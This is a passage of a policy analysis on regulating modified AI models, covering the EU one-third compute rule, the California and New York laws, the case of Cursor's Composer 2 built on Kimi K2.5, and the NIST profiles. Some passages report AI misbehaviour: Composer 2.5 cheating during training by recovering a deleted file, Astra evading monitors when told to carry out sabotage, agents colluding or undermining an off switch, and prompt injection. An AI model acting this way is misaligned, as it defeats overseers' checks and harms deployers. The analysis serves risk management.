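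The alternative is to test how much the model's behaviour has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) explored this as experts working for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, while the guidelines were being prepared. Their study, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, proposes two ways to measure the change. It is independent and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

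Their preferred method gives the original and the modified model a level in each of four cognitive domains and adds up the differences to get a distance. If the original is at levels 4, 3, 5 and 4 and the modified model is at 4, 3, 5 and 6, the distance is 2. If training had raised every domain by one level, the distance would be 4. A regulator would treat the modified model as new if the distance exceeded a chosen limit.

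The other method compares the models' answers to individual test questions. It uses a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement to be expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

With observed agreement of 0.85 and expected agreement of 0.60, the result is 0.25 ÷ 0.40, or about 0.63. A score of 1 means the models always choose the same answer with complete confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would. A low score would suggest a new model.

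Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the capability levels because they capture broad changes and depend less on the choice of questions. They acknowledge that, for the same reason, the method could miss a model that had improved at only a few specific tasks. It would be poor at detecting that someone had trained a general model to find software vulnerabilities. It could also miss the loss of refusals, since a model that has become willing to help with a weapon may be no more capable than before. The researchers suggest adding a profile of the model's tendencies but leave this for later work.

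CAPA could detect narrower changes if the regulator chose suitable questions, such as a set of dangerous requests. But it was designed mainly for multiple-choice tests, and an agent's success on a network doesn't fit that format well.

Neither method would bring scaffolding under the rules for models. The researchers classify scaffolding, tools and better prompts as changes to the system, which can improve performance without altering the model.

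They also consider indicators that are easier to measure, including computing power, cost and the amount of data. They warn that the same amount of computing can have different effects depending on the training method, and that adding a skill is much harder than removing one. Before relying on an indicator, they would modify several models by varying amounts and check whether it predicted the change in behaviour. The Commission adopted the one-third rule without publishing such a test, so the fraction is better understood as a policy choice than as a measured point at which a modified model becomes a different model.

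In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with a structured review of the harm a modification could introduce or increase. The original provider would test the base model on standard benchmarks, and the firm that adapts it would test it in its intended setting. If the original provider keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can run both versions to see which one produces the fault. This would suit the insurer well, since one of the paper's examples is a chatbot that assesses eligibility for car insurance and discriminates because of biases in the company's old data. The proposal would be harder to enforce than the one-third rule, because a firm would have to judge the harm before it knew whether the duties apply.

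### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

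This law addresses capability thresholds more directly than the AI Act itself does. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's newer framework uses much lower harm figures because of the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The developer still decides which capabilities are dangerous and how to test for them.

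A large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and say how far outside evaluators were involved, before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. It can redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security. The law gives downstream firms no special right to the findings, but they can read what is published. A European bank may therefore learn more about a model's tests from a report published for California than from the documents it is entitled to under Article 53.

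The computing total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer" applies to an earlier model. This is clear enough when one company does all the training. If it uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP at first and 2 × 10^25 later, it has passed 10^26.

California's law is less clear about a second company that modifies a model. Suppose a firm downloads an open model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 3 × 10^25 of its own. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold, so the result looks like a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, and this firm used less than a third of that amount. The better reading is probably that the firm isn't a frontier developer. The opposite reading would cover anyone who made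 a small material change to a model already above 10^26 FLOP, although the revenue test would still exempt the smallest firms from the heaviest duties.

In the EU, the same firm would be a provider because it used 3 × 10^25 operations, more than a third of the original model's 8 × 10^25 (about 2.7 × 10^25). It would have to notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties. In California, it might have no duties under the frontier law, and the original developer might have none either, because its model was below 10^26. Neither the insurer nor the security company is likely to come near the California threshold under either reading that counts a firm's own computing.

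New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, was amended and now resembles the California law. It also targets large developers of frontier models, so its main duties do not apply to an ordinary downstream firm. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

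### Three ways to deal with downstream developers

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares policymakers' options. It was written before the Commission published its guidelines. Unlike the one-third rule, its analysis covers firms that only add scaffolding.

Policymakers could regulate downstream developers directly, for example by requiring them to test modified models for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. This puts the duty on the party that makes the change. But there are many of these developers, from individuals to large corporations, and most add little risk. They may also lack the access to the original model that proper testing requires. Williams and colleagues would therefore use criteria to select the developers most likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level.

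Another option is to require upstream developers to limit the risk from modifications, through safeguards or restrictions on what customers may change. Upstream developers are fewer than downstream firms and usually have more money and expertise. But they can't predict every modification, and they might forbid useful ones to protect themselves. If their measures failed, the regulator might have no power to act against the downstream firm directly.

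Policymakers could also leave regulation as it is, issue voluntary guidance and clarify how the law of negligence and other civil wrongs applies. The profiles published by NIST, the US standards agency, are an example of such guidance. This approach keeps the rules narrow but may not prevent serious harm.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance for both upstream developers and downstream firms, and include the risks of modification in any rules for upstream developers. They also recommend that governments watch the downstream market and be ready to add targeted duties if some firms can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. The EU has gone slightly further and already gives duties to downstream firms, but only to those that pass a limit few reach.

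One comparison in the paper is with the certification of modified aircraft. If a company other than the manufacturer wants to make a major change to a certified design, such as fitting a different engine, it needs a supplemental certificate showing that the changed aircraft is still airworthy. The manufacturer remains responsible for the original design and the modifier for the change. Whether a change is major depends on its effect on weight, structural strength, reliability and the like, so a small part that weakens a wing can require certification while extensive work on the seat covers may not.

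The aviation rules are closer to a test of behaviour than to the one-third rule. A similar system for AI would require the security company to show what its scaffolding adds, even if it had done little training. But aviation authorities have detailed airworthiness standards to apply, while no regulator has an agreed standard for a safe hacking agent. Far more people also modify models than modify aircraft. Certification might work for a few kinds of product, such as agents that attack networks or control biology laboratories, but would be excessive for claims assistants.

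Civil liability applies in the meantime. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Hacker and Holweg argue that a firm that substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes its manufacturer under the directive, and that the test for this should match the AI Act's test for becoming a provider. The Commission's guidelines don't settle the question because they exclude liability law. A court could therefore hold a firm responsible as a manufacturer even if its fine-tuning used far less than a third of the original model's training compute.

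The directive lets people claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and some lost data. It wouldn't help a bank whose network an agent had shut down, so the bank would depend largely on its contract with the security company. A policyholder whose claim the insurer wrongly refused would also have to rely on other law, probably insurance law.

### Enforcement at the end of 2026

The model duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes that date as the end of the grace period, though providers of models released before August 2025 still have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, require changes or a recall, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a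 company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can seek it.

The Commission has started to use these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response.

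The AI Office also has a reporting channel for downstream providers, which the security company can use if it thinks OpenAI's documentation is inadequate. It may have to wait for a result, because the evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. An open letter that Uuk describes called on the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' declarations, including their figures for computing power. The one-third rule depends on the same kind of declaration, so a firm close to the limit has an incentive to choose a favourable estimate. The guidelines allow a 30% margin of error.

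The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, as 高 (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet Yicai in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. An insurer that prices health policies with AI therefore has another year to prepare its tests and fundamental rights assessment. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticised the changes as mostly cosmetic, arguing that the EU had delayed the rules without fixing their excessive demands on high-risk systems. The postponement also does not clarify when a modification is substantial.

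The Commission promised to review its guidelines as technology and experience developed, but in May 2026 its page still listed only the July 2025 version. The results on scaffolding and cheap retraining would be good reasons to revise them. The Commission could keep the one-third rule for ordinary fine-tuning and add a second indicator for firms that deliberately remove refusals or train a model to attack networks. Covering scaffolding would be harder and would probably require changing the rules for AI systems.

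President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to contest state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them. The order can't override California's or New York's law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, so Congress is probably less likely to pass a law that removes state rules without replacing them. A federal law that imposes its own duties seems more likely, and it would have to settle whose computing counts when one company retrains another's model.

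## Cursor's Composer 2: a coding model trained on top of Kimi K2.5

Composer 2 is very probably one of the few modifications that reach the EU's one-third limit. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, launched this coding model on 19 March 2026 and presented it as its own. In the launch post, Cursor did not mention that it had started from Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

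### How the base model came to light

Users noticed almost immediately. One wrote in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* that people had found Kimi's name in a web address connected with the new model. Moonshot confirmed the connection on 20 March, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. The company congratulated Cursor, said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation", and explained that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base model next time, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

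Kimi K2.5's licence requires commercial products to display the model's name prominently once they reach 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Cursor was then in talks about a valuation of roughly $50 billion, so it very probably met the revenue threshold, though its commercial agreement may have replaced the requirement. The clause protects Moonshot's credit for the model and does not address safety.

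The missing name also mattered to customers. If the insurer's programmers had started maintaining the claims software with Composer 2 on launch day, the insurer wouldn't have known whose safety tests to look for.

### What Cursor's training added

Later that month, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) named the base model and explained the choice. Cursor had compared Kimi K2.5 with two other open models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on knowledge of programming libraries, keeping track of edits to a file, and predicting the code in Cursor's private codebase. Kimi did best on the first test and DeepSeek on the other two. Cursor chose Kimi for its generally strong performance and its efficiency on Cursor's infrastructure, and none of the published criteria concerned safety.

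Cursor then trained the model in two phases. It first continued Kimi's original training on data that was mostly code. In the second phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempted coding tasks in a copy of Cursor's software, and Cursor adjusted the model's weights to favour what had worked in the better attempts.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 | GPT-5.3-Codex, tested by Cursor |
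|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | No result | 61.3% | 59.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% | 64.8% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% | 74.8% |

Composer 2's gain over Kimi K2.5 varies a lot by test. On CursorBench, which consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers, it is 25 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it is almost 9 points using Cursor's measurement of Kimi's score and less than 1 using Moonshot's. Cursor trained Composer 2 in the same software it used for testing, so part of the gain probably comes from the model being better fitted to that software.

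Cursor also found that reinforcement learning raised both the average success rate and the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed. Other researchers have argued that this kind of training mainly makes a model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. Cursor's result suggests that Composer 2 also learned to solve new ones. Learning to solve new problems could noticeably raise a model's score on OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests, whereas better consistency could not.

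### How much computing Cursor used

Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's own training made up the other three quarters, or about three times the computing used for the base. The EU's limit for a modification is a third of the base's computing, so Cursor used about nine times that limit, however large the base was. A firm reaches the limit once its own training makes up a quarter of the final total.

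The size of B does matter for thresholds set at a fixed number of operations. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, so the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens should use only the 32 billion. Using all the parameters would make the estimate about 32 times too high.

Kimi K2.5 was trained on about 30 trillion tokens in all. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains that Moonshot took a nearly finished version of an earlier model, Kimi K2, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and trained it on about 15 trillion more. This makes B about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting only K2's tokens, which is an easy mistake, would give 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The true figure for B is probably slightly higher than 5.8 × 10^24, because this estimate leaves out several smaller stages of training.

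Robinson's "quarter" could cover all of that training or only the part that turned K2 into K2.5:

| What the quarter covers | Cursor added | Total, including K2 | Cursor's addition compared with the one-third limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 and K2.5 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 9 times |
| Only the step from K2 to K2.5 | 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.5 times |

On either reading, the total is above the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk and well below California's threshold of 10^26. Kimi K2.5 is below both, so Cursor's training would have moved the model into the EU's systemic-risk class. On the narrower reading, Cursor itself added less than 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption applies only if Moonshot's computing is counted too. Counting it seems right, since the AI Act refers to the cumulative computing used to train a model.

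The Decoder reported the quarter as a share of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of existing text. For that to be true, Cursor would have needed 45 to 90 trillion tokens, mostly code, which is hard to believe. Reinforcement learning could easily account for a large amount of computing, so eWeek's version is more likely.

Cursor used some of its computing to generate the attempts the model learned from. The European Commission would probably count this computing, as it does for other private training data. Even if it didn't, Cursor would very probably still be over the limit. Generating a token takes about a third as much computing as training on it, so if Cursor trained on most of what the model generated, leaving out generation would reduce the computing Cursor added by only about a quarter.

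Cursor hasn't published a total, so all these figures depend on one executive's rough ratio. That ratio would have to be badly wrong for Cursor to fall below the one-third limit. Cursor is also fairly clearly the company that modified the model, because it trained the weights itself and sent the updated versions to Fireworks, which ran the attempts.

### Whether a coding model is general-purpose

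The EU's rules for models apply to Composer 2 only if it is a general-purpose model. Sanger told Bloomberg that Cursor had trained the model exclusively on code and that it "won't help you do your taxes". Cursor could therefore argue that the model's range of tasks is too narrow to qualify, like that of the physics simulator the Commission excludes in its guidelines.

This argument is fairly weak. Before Cursor modified it, Kimi K2.5 had been trained on an enormous amount of general text and images, and it scored 87.6% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Training on code may have weakened that knowledge but probably didn't erase it. Cursor's technical report also describes the data for its first phase as "code-dominated", so the data may have included other material. Software work is also varied, since Composer 2 has to understand vague complaints in English, search the web,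 write plans and run commands on a computer.

Selling the model only inside Cursor's editor makes little difference under the AI Act. The Act's definition applies however a company puts a model on the market, and the Act's recitals cover a provider that builds its own model into its own product. The definition also refers to models that other systems can incorporate. Cursor says on its *Composer* page that the newer Composer 2.5 is available only in Cursor, but it also offers a development kit for building other agents on the model.

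Cursor could provide better evidence by giving Composer 2 the general tests that Moonshot gave Kimi K2.5. If Composer 2 scored far lower than Kimi K2.5 in science and general knowledge, the case for calling it narrow would be much stronger. That result would also be mildly reassuring about biological weapons, because a model that had lost most of its scientific knowledge would be less useful to a novice trying to make one.

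If regulators accepted that Composer 2 was too narrow for the EU's model rules to apply, Cursor would have no duty under those rules to test it for dangerous abilities. The model's narrowness would not be reassuring about hacking, which depends heavily on coding, the field in which Cursor specialised it.

### No rating to pass on

Composer 2 did about as well in Cursor's tests as GPT-5.3-Codex, another coding model, which OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. This doesn't show that Composer 2 is equally good at hacking, because the tests measure software work. OpenAI also reports a much higher Terminal-Bench score for GPT-5.3-Codex, 77.3%, than Cursor measured. But Cursor can't easily argue that its model is too far behind the frontier to need testing.

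Moonshot gave Cursor no rating to start from. Kimi K2.5 scored 41.3% on CyberGym, according to Moonshot's paper on the model. In that test, a model gets a general description of a known flaw in open-source software and has to find the flaw. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 50.6% and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 17.3%. Moonshot presents its score as an achievement and doesn't link it to any safeguards. The company doesn't appear to have published an assessment of how the model could contribute to biological or cyber attacks.

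Fireworks doesn't appear to have published one either. Its listing in Microsoft's catalogue, *Kimi K2.5*, tells customers to evaluate whether the data sharing between Microsoft and Fireworks suits them. NVIDIA also offers the model, and states in its own listing, *Kimi-K2.5*, that it neither owns nor developed it.

The government institutes UK AISI and CAISI have tested related models, but neither appears to have published a test of K2.5 or Composer 2, and no other outside assessment of Composer 2's hacking or biology abilities seems to be public. In November 2025, CAISI tested an earlier version, Kimi K2 Thinking, which solved 50.5% of the tasks on CVE-Bench and 40.0% on Cybench. GPT-5, which OpenAI had rated below High, solved 65.6% and 73.5%. These results are reassuring about K2 Thinking, but they don't cover the further training that Moonshot did for K2.5 and Cursor did for Composer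 2. Both institutes tested K2.5's successor, Kimi K3, in July 2026.

Even a careful rating of Kimi K2.5 might not have covered training as extensive as Cursor's. OpenAI tested gpt-oss against a simulated attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour, Cursor's training would have cost between $12 million and $24 million, although its newer chips may have lowered that cost. Cursor was training the model to write software rather than to attack it, but a test with a much smaller budget couldn't rule out the capabilities that so much training might add.

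Moonshot could fairly reply that it can't be expected to predict the effects of a modification larger than the original training. The Commission gives much the same reason for its one-third rule. Cursor keeps Composer 2's weights private and can cut off a customer, while anyone can download Kimi K2.5 and retrain it in secret. Composer 2 therefore adds to the risk mainly if Cursor's training made it substantially more dangerous than Kimi K2.5, which nobody has publicly tested.

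The lack of a rating may also give Cursor a small commercial advantage. When Cursor ran Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's safety filters blocked five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3-Codex, which Cursor counted as failures. Those blocks probably came from the safeguards OpenAI added because of its High ratings. The security company might find a model without such filters more convenient for its agent, but Cursor's technical report doesn't include how often Composer 2 refuses requests to attack a system.

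### Testing a model that keeps changing

Cursor is well placed to fill the gap. It has the weights of both Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2, the software its customers use, and a system that can run hundreds of thousands of isolated computers while controlling their internet access. It could give both models the same hacking tasks, in the same software and with the same token budget, and measure how much its training had added to the model's hacking ability.

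Cursor already watches for some unwanted behaviour. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the newer model found ways to cheat during training. In one task, Cursor had deleted part of a program and asked the model to rebuild it. The model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a missing piece. In another case, it decompiled Java code (turned the compiled program back into something readable) to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools and treated them as a training problem. Security researchers use the same kind of reverse engineering to find vulnerabilities, so there is good reason to test for that ability directly, even though neither case was an attack.

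One test before launch wouldn't be enough, because Cursor has also trained Composer on its users' interactions with the product, releasing improved versions several times a day. If Cursor released three a day and repeated its tests every six months, the interval G42 and Microsoft use in some cases, it would release about 540 versions between tests. Cursor could run a short automated test on every version and a full assessment whenever the results rose noticeably.

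### Composer 2.5 and the Grok models

Cursor kept Sanger's promise and named Kimi K2.5 when it launched Composer 2.5. The new model starts from the same base, but Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic training tasks. It scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench, up from Composer 2's 61.7%, and 63.2% on a harder version of CursorBench, up from 52.2%. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it scored 63 on an independent index of coding agents, compared with 67 for Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. Cursor's launch post included no biology or cybersecurity assessment.

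Cursor attributes 85% of Composer 2.5's compute to its own training. Its chart lists K2 and K2.5 separately, which suggests that the remaining 15% covers both. If so, the total compute is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Cursor's share is 17 times the one-third limit.

Cursor announced that it would train its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, using ten times as much computing. Ten times the estimate for Composer 2.5 is almost 4 × 10^26 FLOP, well above California's threshold. In June, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, described a model with 1.5 trillion parameters that would not be limited to programming, as the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹* (2026) reported. Cursor would have difficulty arguing that such a model is too narrow to be general-purpose.

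The model was probably Grok 4.5, the first that SpaceXAI trained with Cursor. On 9 July, Moon (2026) reported its launch in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. The two companies had meant their joint model to compete with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor (2026) described Grok 4.6, released that week, as an early look at what they could build together. Cursor now calls the product Grok Build on its website.

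If the computing estimate is right, California law requires SpaceX to publish its capability thresholds and a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment for the new Grok models. Composer 2.5 is below the law's computing threshold, so the insurer's programmers could lose that information by switching from Grok to the cheaper Composer model.

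## What the NIST profiles ask of a deployer

A firm can still assess the risks of its own product if the model it builds on has no published rating, as with Composer 2.5, or has one that covers the wrong harms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on how to do this.

Most of the profiles' guidance for deployers builds on the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which NIST published in January 2023 and is now revising. The framework is voluntary. It divides the work into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (describe the use and what could go wrong), measure (test) and manage (act on the results).

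A profile adapts this framework to one technology or setting by selecting the actions that matter there. NIST's profile for generative AI is *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as AI 600-1. AI 600-1 says a profile should reflect the "requirements, risk tolerance, and resources" of whoever uses it. It has no equivalent of the High or Critical thresholds. The organisation decides how much risk it will accept and chooses actions to stay within that limit.

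Some of these documents have new names. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", and NIST is updating its pages. The new term covers the same systems, so "SI" in a title doesn't mean the guidance is for unusually capable models.

### The Generative AI Profile

AI 600-1 is for organisations that develop or use generative AI, and each one decides which actions apply to it. The profile lists twelve risks. Two of them, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and help with cyberattacks, overlap with OpenAI's thresholds. Most of the others don't, including confident false statements, leaks of personal data, bias, and people relying too heavily on the system.

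Another of the twelve risks concerns components bought from others. NIST warns that when a product combines many suppliers' models and data, it may be hard to trace a fault to any one of them. It suggests that an organisation keep an inventory of its AI systems that records the underlying model and version of each. An insurer that adopted Composer 2 on launch day couldn't have recorded the underlying model, because Cursor hadn't disclosed that it was Kimi K2.5.

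Three of the suggested actions are particularly useful to a deployer:

- Re-evaluate any model that someone has fine-tuned or enhanced on top of a third party's model.
- Re-evaluate the risks when adapting a model to a new field, and set up a warning system to detect when people have started using it in one.
- Check suppliers' contracts for who is liable, whether the supplier must report serious incidents, and how quickly it must provide support.

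The first has no minimum size, so it covers far more firms than the EU's one-third rule. The security company's scaffolding would probably count as an enhancement. The second would help the insurer notice a manager using the claims assistant to set health premiums.

The profile is somewhat dated. NIST limited it to risks for which there was already evidence, and as of July 2024 the research it relied on had found that language models offered minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine provides. A year later, OpenAI treated a model as High in biology. Many of the profile's actions also concern the origin of digital content, such as how to identify AI-made images, because this was one of the four topics NIST's working group focused on. A firm with a text-based agent can skip many of those actions.

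### Who does what about misuse

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) is closer in subject to OpenAI's thresholds. It covers general models that could seriously threaten public safety if deliberately misused. These include models that substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make biological weapons, or that enable powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Both descriptions resemble OpenAI's High level, but NIST uses them to decide which models the guidance covers and doesn't rank those models further.

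The guidance is mainly for the initial developer, who in NIST's words has "the most insight into model design characteristics, development process, and baseline capabilities". NIST gives the other parties smaller roles:

| Party | Its part in managing misuse |
|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Protect the weights and other sensitive parts of the model |
| Model-hosting platform | Set terms of service, watch for misuse and report it |
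| Firm that adapts or deploys the model | Start from the developer's information, add safeguards suited to the product, and monitor its use |
| Outside evaluator | Test the model and help to set standards for audits |
| User | Report misuse and flaws |

The main passage for adapters and deployers says that "AI systems may inherit misuse risks from upstream foundation models". It says these firms should use what the developer shares "as a starting point" and pay particular attention to two of the document's seven objectives: reducing risk before deployment, and monitoring and responding to misuse afterwards.

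Measuring the risk is a separate objective, which NIST does not single out for these firms, although it says they can review all seven objectives if necessary. This narrower focus suits the insurer but is questionable advice for the security company, whose scaffolding may change the result. Elsewhere in the draft, NIST recommends retesting a model, with thorough elicitation, once it is part of a downstream system, and allowing for attackers with more resources than the testers. The security company, or a tester it hires, would need to do this for its agent.

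A deployer that follows the guidance would first ask the developer for its test methods, results and recommended precautions, which NIST encourages developers to share. It would then estimate the risk that remains with its own safeguards in place, and limit or delay the launch if that risk is too high. NIST also suggests leaving a margin of safety, because attackers will keep finding ways to improve a model or get around its protections.

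The guidance covers only deliberate misuse, so it doesn't address an agent that damages a customer's network by mistake. AI 800-1 was also still a draft in October 2026, according to a NIST page updated that month. In *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST had asked for comments on the second draft by 15 March 2025.

### The Cyber AI Profile

The preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, December 2025) builds on a different general framework, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. It is written for any organisation that uses AI, whether it builds or buys the technology, and assumes that the organisation already has a cybersecurity programme.

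The draft has three parts: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. For a deployer, the measures in the first part include covering AI in staff training, protecting the system from hostile inputs and keeping its data accurate. Megas and colleagues also include an AI system's suppliers, and the other systems and data it depends on, in what an organisation has to secure.

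The third part makes the developer's rating relevant even to companies that use no AI. Now that GPT-6 Astra has reached Critical, attackers may get similar abilities from another model, perhaps an open one, so these companies have reason to read the rating and patch their systems faster.

NIST held three online working sessions on the profile in April and May 2026. According to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the agency is still reviewing the comments it received.

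### Agents and critical infrastructure

NIST has started several projects that would suit the security company or a power plant better, but none has yet produced much that a deployer could follow.

The most practical of these is probably a set of control overlays. NIST has a large catalogue of security controls, such as rules on passwords and access, and an overlay selects and adjusts them for a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists planned overlays for a single agent, several agents working together, language-model assistants, predictive AI and developers. So far the page has only a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline of the overlay for predictive AI.

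NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) began in February with plans to support industry standards, open protocols and research on how to verify agents' identities. That research matters to a deployer because a network can't enforce an agent's permissions if it can't distinguish the agent from the employee whose account it uses. NIST's early requests for comments covered agent security, identity and authorisation.

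In April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile for critical infrastructure, which includes energy, water and transportation (ANSI, *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). The profile is meant to help operators choose precautions and then tell developers and suppliers what the operators need from them. NIST does not appear to have released a draft. Meanwhile, an electricity company that runs AI in the cloud can use the Energy Department's voluntary cloud profile of 1 December. It also follows the Cybersecurity Framework, but it covers cloud services rather than AI (Ampyx Cyber, *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile*, 2026).

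### Berkeley's additions

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, has written two profiles that build on NIST's framework and, unlike NIST's own profiles, propose thresholds. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) covers general-purpose models. The second, released in February 2026, covers agents.

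The agent profile argues that methods designed around a model can't adequately handle a system that makes decisions and sets its own intermediate goals, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The risks it covers include agents that undermine human oversight, copy themselves or collude with other agents.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) agrees that these risks are real but objects to the profile's remedies. It argues that the profile still depends on the model-centred approach that the profile itself criticises, and that its controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address". For example, an off switch is of little use against an agent that can change the rules for when the switch works.

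OpenAI's own tests give this objection some support. In those tests, Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules overall, so the results don't show that the model evades monitoring in ordinary use. But they are one more reason for a deployer to keep the off switch where the agent can't access it.

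### Risks that High and Critical don't track

Suppose a water utility wants an agent, built on Astra, to read its sensor data and maintenance reports, suggest pump settings and draft work orders. The utility has no plans to hack anyone or make a pathogen. Its worries are more ordinary:

| Risk | How it might happen at the utility | What High and Critical cover |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds its authority | Asked to report low pressure, it changes the pump settings as well | Required protections against misalignment may help, but the levels don't measure this |
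| Prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the model reads | Hidden text in a contractor's report tells the agent to send out a map of the network | Not the chance of it happening, though hacking ability could make the result worse |
| Data loss | It deletes a year of sensor readings while tidying a database | Nothing |
| Wrong advice | It recommends a pump setting that could burst an old pipe | Nothing |

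OpenAI tests for some of these problems but reports the results separately from the Critical rating. It found Astra significantly more resistant to prompt injection than Sol, and significantly less likely to lose data, take excessive access or get around controls. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

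These results are encouraging, but they compare Astra with an older model, mostly on office and software work. They don't measure how often the agent would do something wrong at a pumping station. If Astra made serious errors at half Sol's rate but the utility gave it twice as many tasks, the number of serious errors would be the same. Those errors could also have worse consequences if the utility gave Astra more access.

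The Critical rating still matters for prompt injection. An intruder who hijacks a weak model inside the utility may steal a few documents. With Astra, the intruder might gain control of a model skilled at hacking that is already behind the firewall. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misalignment whenever customers use it with tools. OpenAI's refusals and monitoring may stop the attack, but the company doesn't know which valve commands are normal.

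### A water utility fills in a profile

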